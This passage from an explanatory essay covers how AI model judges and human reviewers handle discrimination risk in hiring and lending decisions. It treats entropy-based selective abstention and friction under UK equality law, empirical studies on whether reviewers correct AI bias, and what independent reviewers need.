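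Calibration against human labels partly protects against overconfidence. If the model is often wrong when it is confident, few confidence thresholds will meet the accuracy target, and most files will go to people. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy across the files the model decides. Suppose it decides 1,000 files, of which 100 concern disability. It could be wrong about all 100 and right about the other 900, and still meet a 90% target.

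*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model skip uncertain cases generally raises its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. An evaluator should therefore check the judge's errors separately for each protected characteristic, and send people the uncertain verdicts along with a random sample of the confident ones.

### Selective abstention and selective friction

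Employers and banks can use the same technique for individual decisions. Sargeant and colleagues analyse two versions of it under UK law. Both start from the probability p that a model assigns to an outcome, such as an applicant being suitable, and measure uncertainty by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. The organisation chooses a threshold τ and treats any prediction with an entropy of at least τ as uncertain. With a threshold of 0.72, for example, predictions between about 20% and 80% count as uncertain.

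Under selective abstention, the system hides uncertain predictions and a person decides without them. As a result, only some applicants get a decision made with the model's help. The threshold for hiding a prediction is the same for everyone, but predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare or poorly described in the training data.

Suppose the CV program is uncertain about 100 of the 1,000 men and 250 of the 1,000 women, perhaps because its training data included few careers with long breaks. It refers all 350 applications to recruiters, who take two weeks to read them. If a fifth of these applicants are still waiting when the interview places run out, 50 women and 20 men lose their chance of an interview because of the delay alone. An auditor could easily miss this because the program decides 75% of the women's applications and 90% of the men's without a referral, a ratio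 of 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

A rejected woman could challenge the referral rule itself under section 19 of the Equality Act. The rule is a neutral criterion that applies to everyone, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that slower and less consistent decisions are a particular disadvantage. They think direct discrimination is unlikely, because entropy depends on too many things besides group membership to be a close enough proxy for it.

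The employer could reply that it wants to avoid wrongful rejections, which is a legitimate aim. It would need evidence that recruiters make fewer mistakes than the program in uncertain cases. It would also have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful method, such as recalibrating the program for women or setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds carry the same legal risk as separate cutoff scores.

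An evaluator's rule for referring cases to a person could have the same effect. If a model judge is less certain about complaints from a small ethnic minority, more of those complaints will be referred, and the complainants will wait longer for an answer.

Selective friction avoids the two tracks. The person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the person still has the model's information.

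Sargeant and colleagues are much less sure that flagging cases for a person leads to better decisions. A recruiter in a hurry may ignore the flag, or read it as a mark against the applicant. They worry most about cases where the model tentatively favours someone and the person overrules it. If more women than men receive flags, such decisions could widen the gap. They cite research in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged, though a few decision makers outperformed the model.

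The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in State v. Loomis (2016), allowing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, if the scores came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to assess the tool and the score can still anchor their decision.

UK data protection law also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, even one who never changes a decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the safeguards for solely automated decisions, including the right to contest the result, don't apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement". It is still unclear how much involvement counts as meaningful.

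### Do human reviewers correct discrimination?

The largest experiment on this question suggests that reviewers do not reliably correct discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The researchers had trained AI systems on results from 528 members of the public, who added up numbers and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The "generic" systems used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" systems left both out.

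Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair system, and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Following either system more closely would have improved the hiring decisions:

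| Average sums completed | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the applicants they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| By the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The weak advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly preferred women, by 4.2 percentage points when the candidates were otherwise equal. This preference disappeared with the fair system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the generic system turned the preference into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

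The professionals also rated the two kinds of system as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and they generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

The tasks were artificial, and the professionals knew only six facts about each person, so the effects may differ in size in real recruitment. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that reviewers will remove a bias once warned about it.

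Evidence from real recruitment is more favourable. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. An AI system suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy, which recruiters can look at or skip. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity.

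| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |

When recruiters looked at the suggestions, the candidates they contacted from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, and the candidates they then found on their own had a ratio of 0.876. The recruiters therefore reduced the AI's disparity partly by adding people it had not suggested. Someone who can only approve or reject a recommendation cannot do this. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photographs and sex from the recruiters, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw each person's sex and nationality.

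The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is weak evidence that AI made them fairer. Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed in other ways. The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, including people not qualified for the job.

Both studies concern people who review individual decisions. In the Dutch student grant case, employees doing such reviews made the disparity much larger. None of this shows how well a lawyer would review an evaluator's finding about a whole system, because that is a different task with different evidence.

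### What reviewers need

A reviewer of the CV program needs the complete file that the model judge received, with the applicant's objections, the precedents and the reason for the referral. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of documentation for a hiring system, starting with the task, the risks, the inputs and outputs, and how much the system decides alone. The reviewer should write down a provisional view before reading the model's verdict. This takes longer, but it reduces the risk of anchoring on the verdict and shows how often the verdict changes the reviewer's mind.

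She must also understand both discrimination law and the statistics, or work with someone who does. General professional experience is not enough. Most participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had worked in their field for at least three years and regularly used data. Practice files with known answers would help. So would feedback on earlier decisions, which the professionals interviewed said they lacked.

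Before choosing a threshold, the evaluator can estimate how long human review would take. If a model judge decides 56% of 1,000 files, as it did with the summaries, people must decide the other 440. At one day each, this would take two people a year. An organisation that cannot pay for this should evaluate fewer systems rather than tolerate a higher error rate, which would leave more mistakes unreviewed.

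The reviewer should be independent, because the professionals interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisations' guidelines. A reviewer who reports to the head of recruitment may hesitate to say that the company's new program is unlawful. She should report to someone who does not depend on the program's success, and the employer should not be able to replace her for findings it dislikes.

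The organisation also needs to check the reviewers. Sargeant and colleagues want the organisation to record the model's uncertainty, whether the system raised a flag, and whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction and why. An evaluator can then compare override rates between groups. If recruiters reject 30% of the women whom the system recommends and 15% of the men, the employer has to justify the recruiters' practice as well.

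Finally, the reviewer needs the power to act on what she finds. If she can only change the result for one applicant, the program will still penalize others for career breaks. She should be able to suspend the program while the vendor tests a version without the penalty. She should also be able to reopen past rejections, as the Dutch government did when it reversed more than a decade of decisions about student grants.
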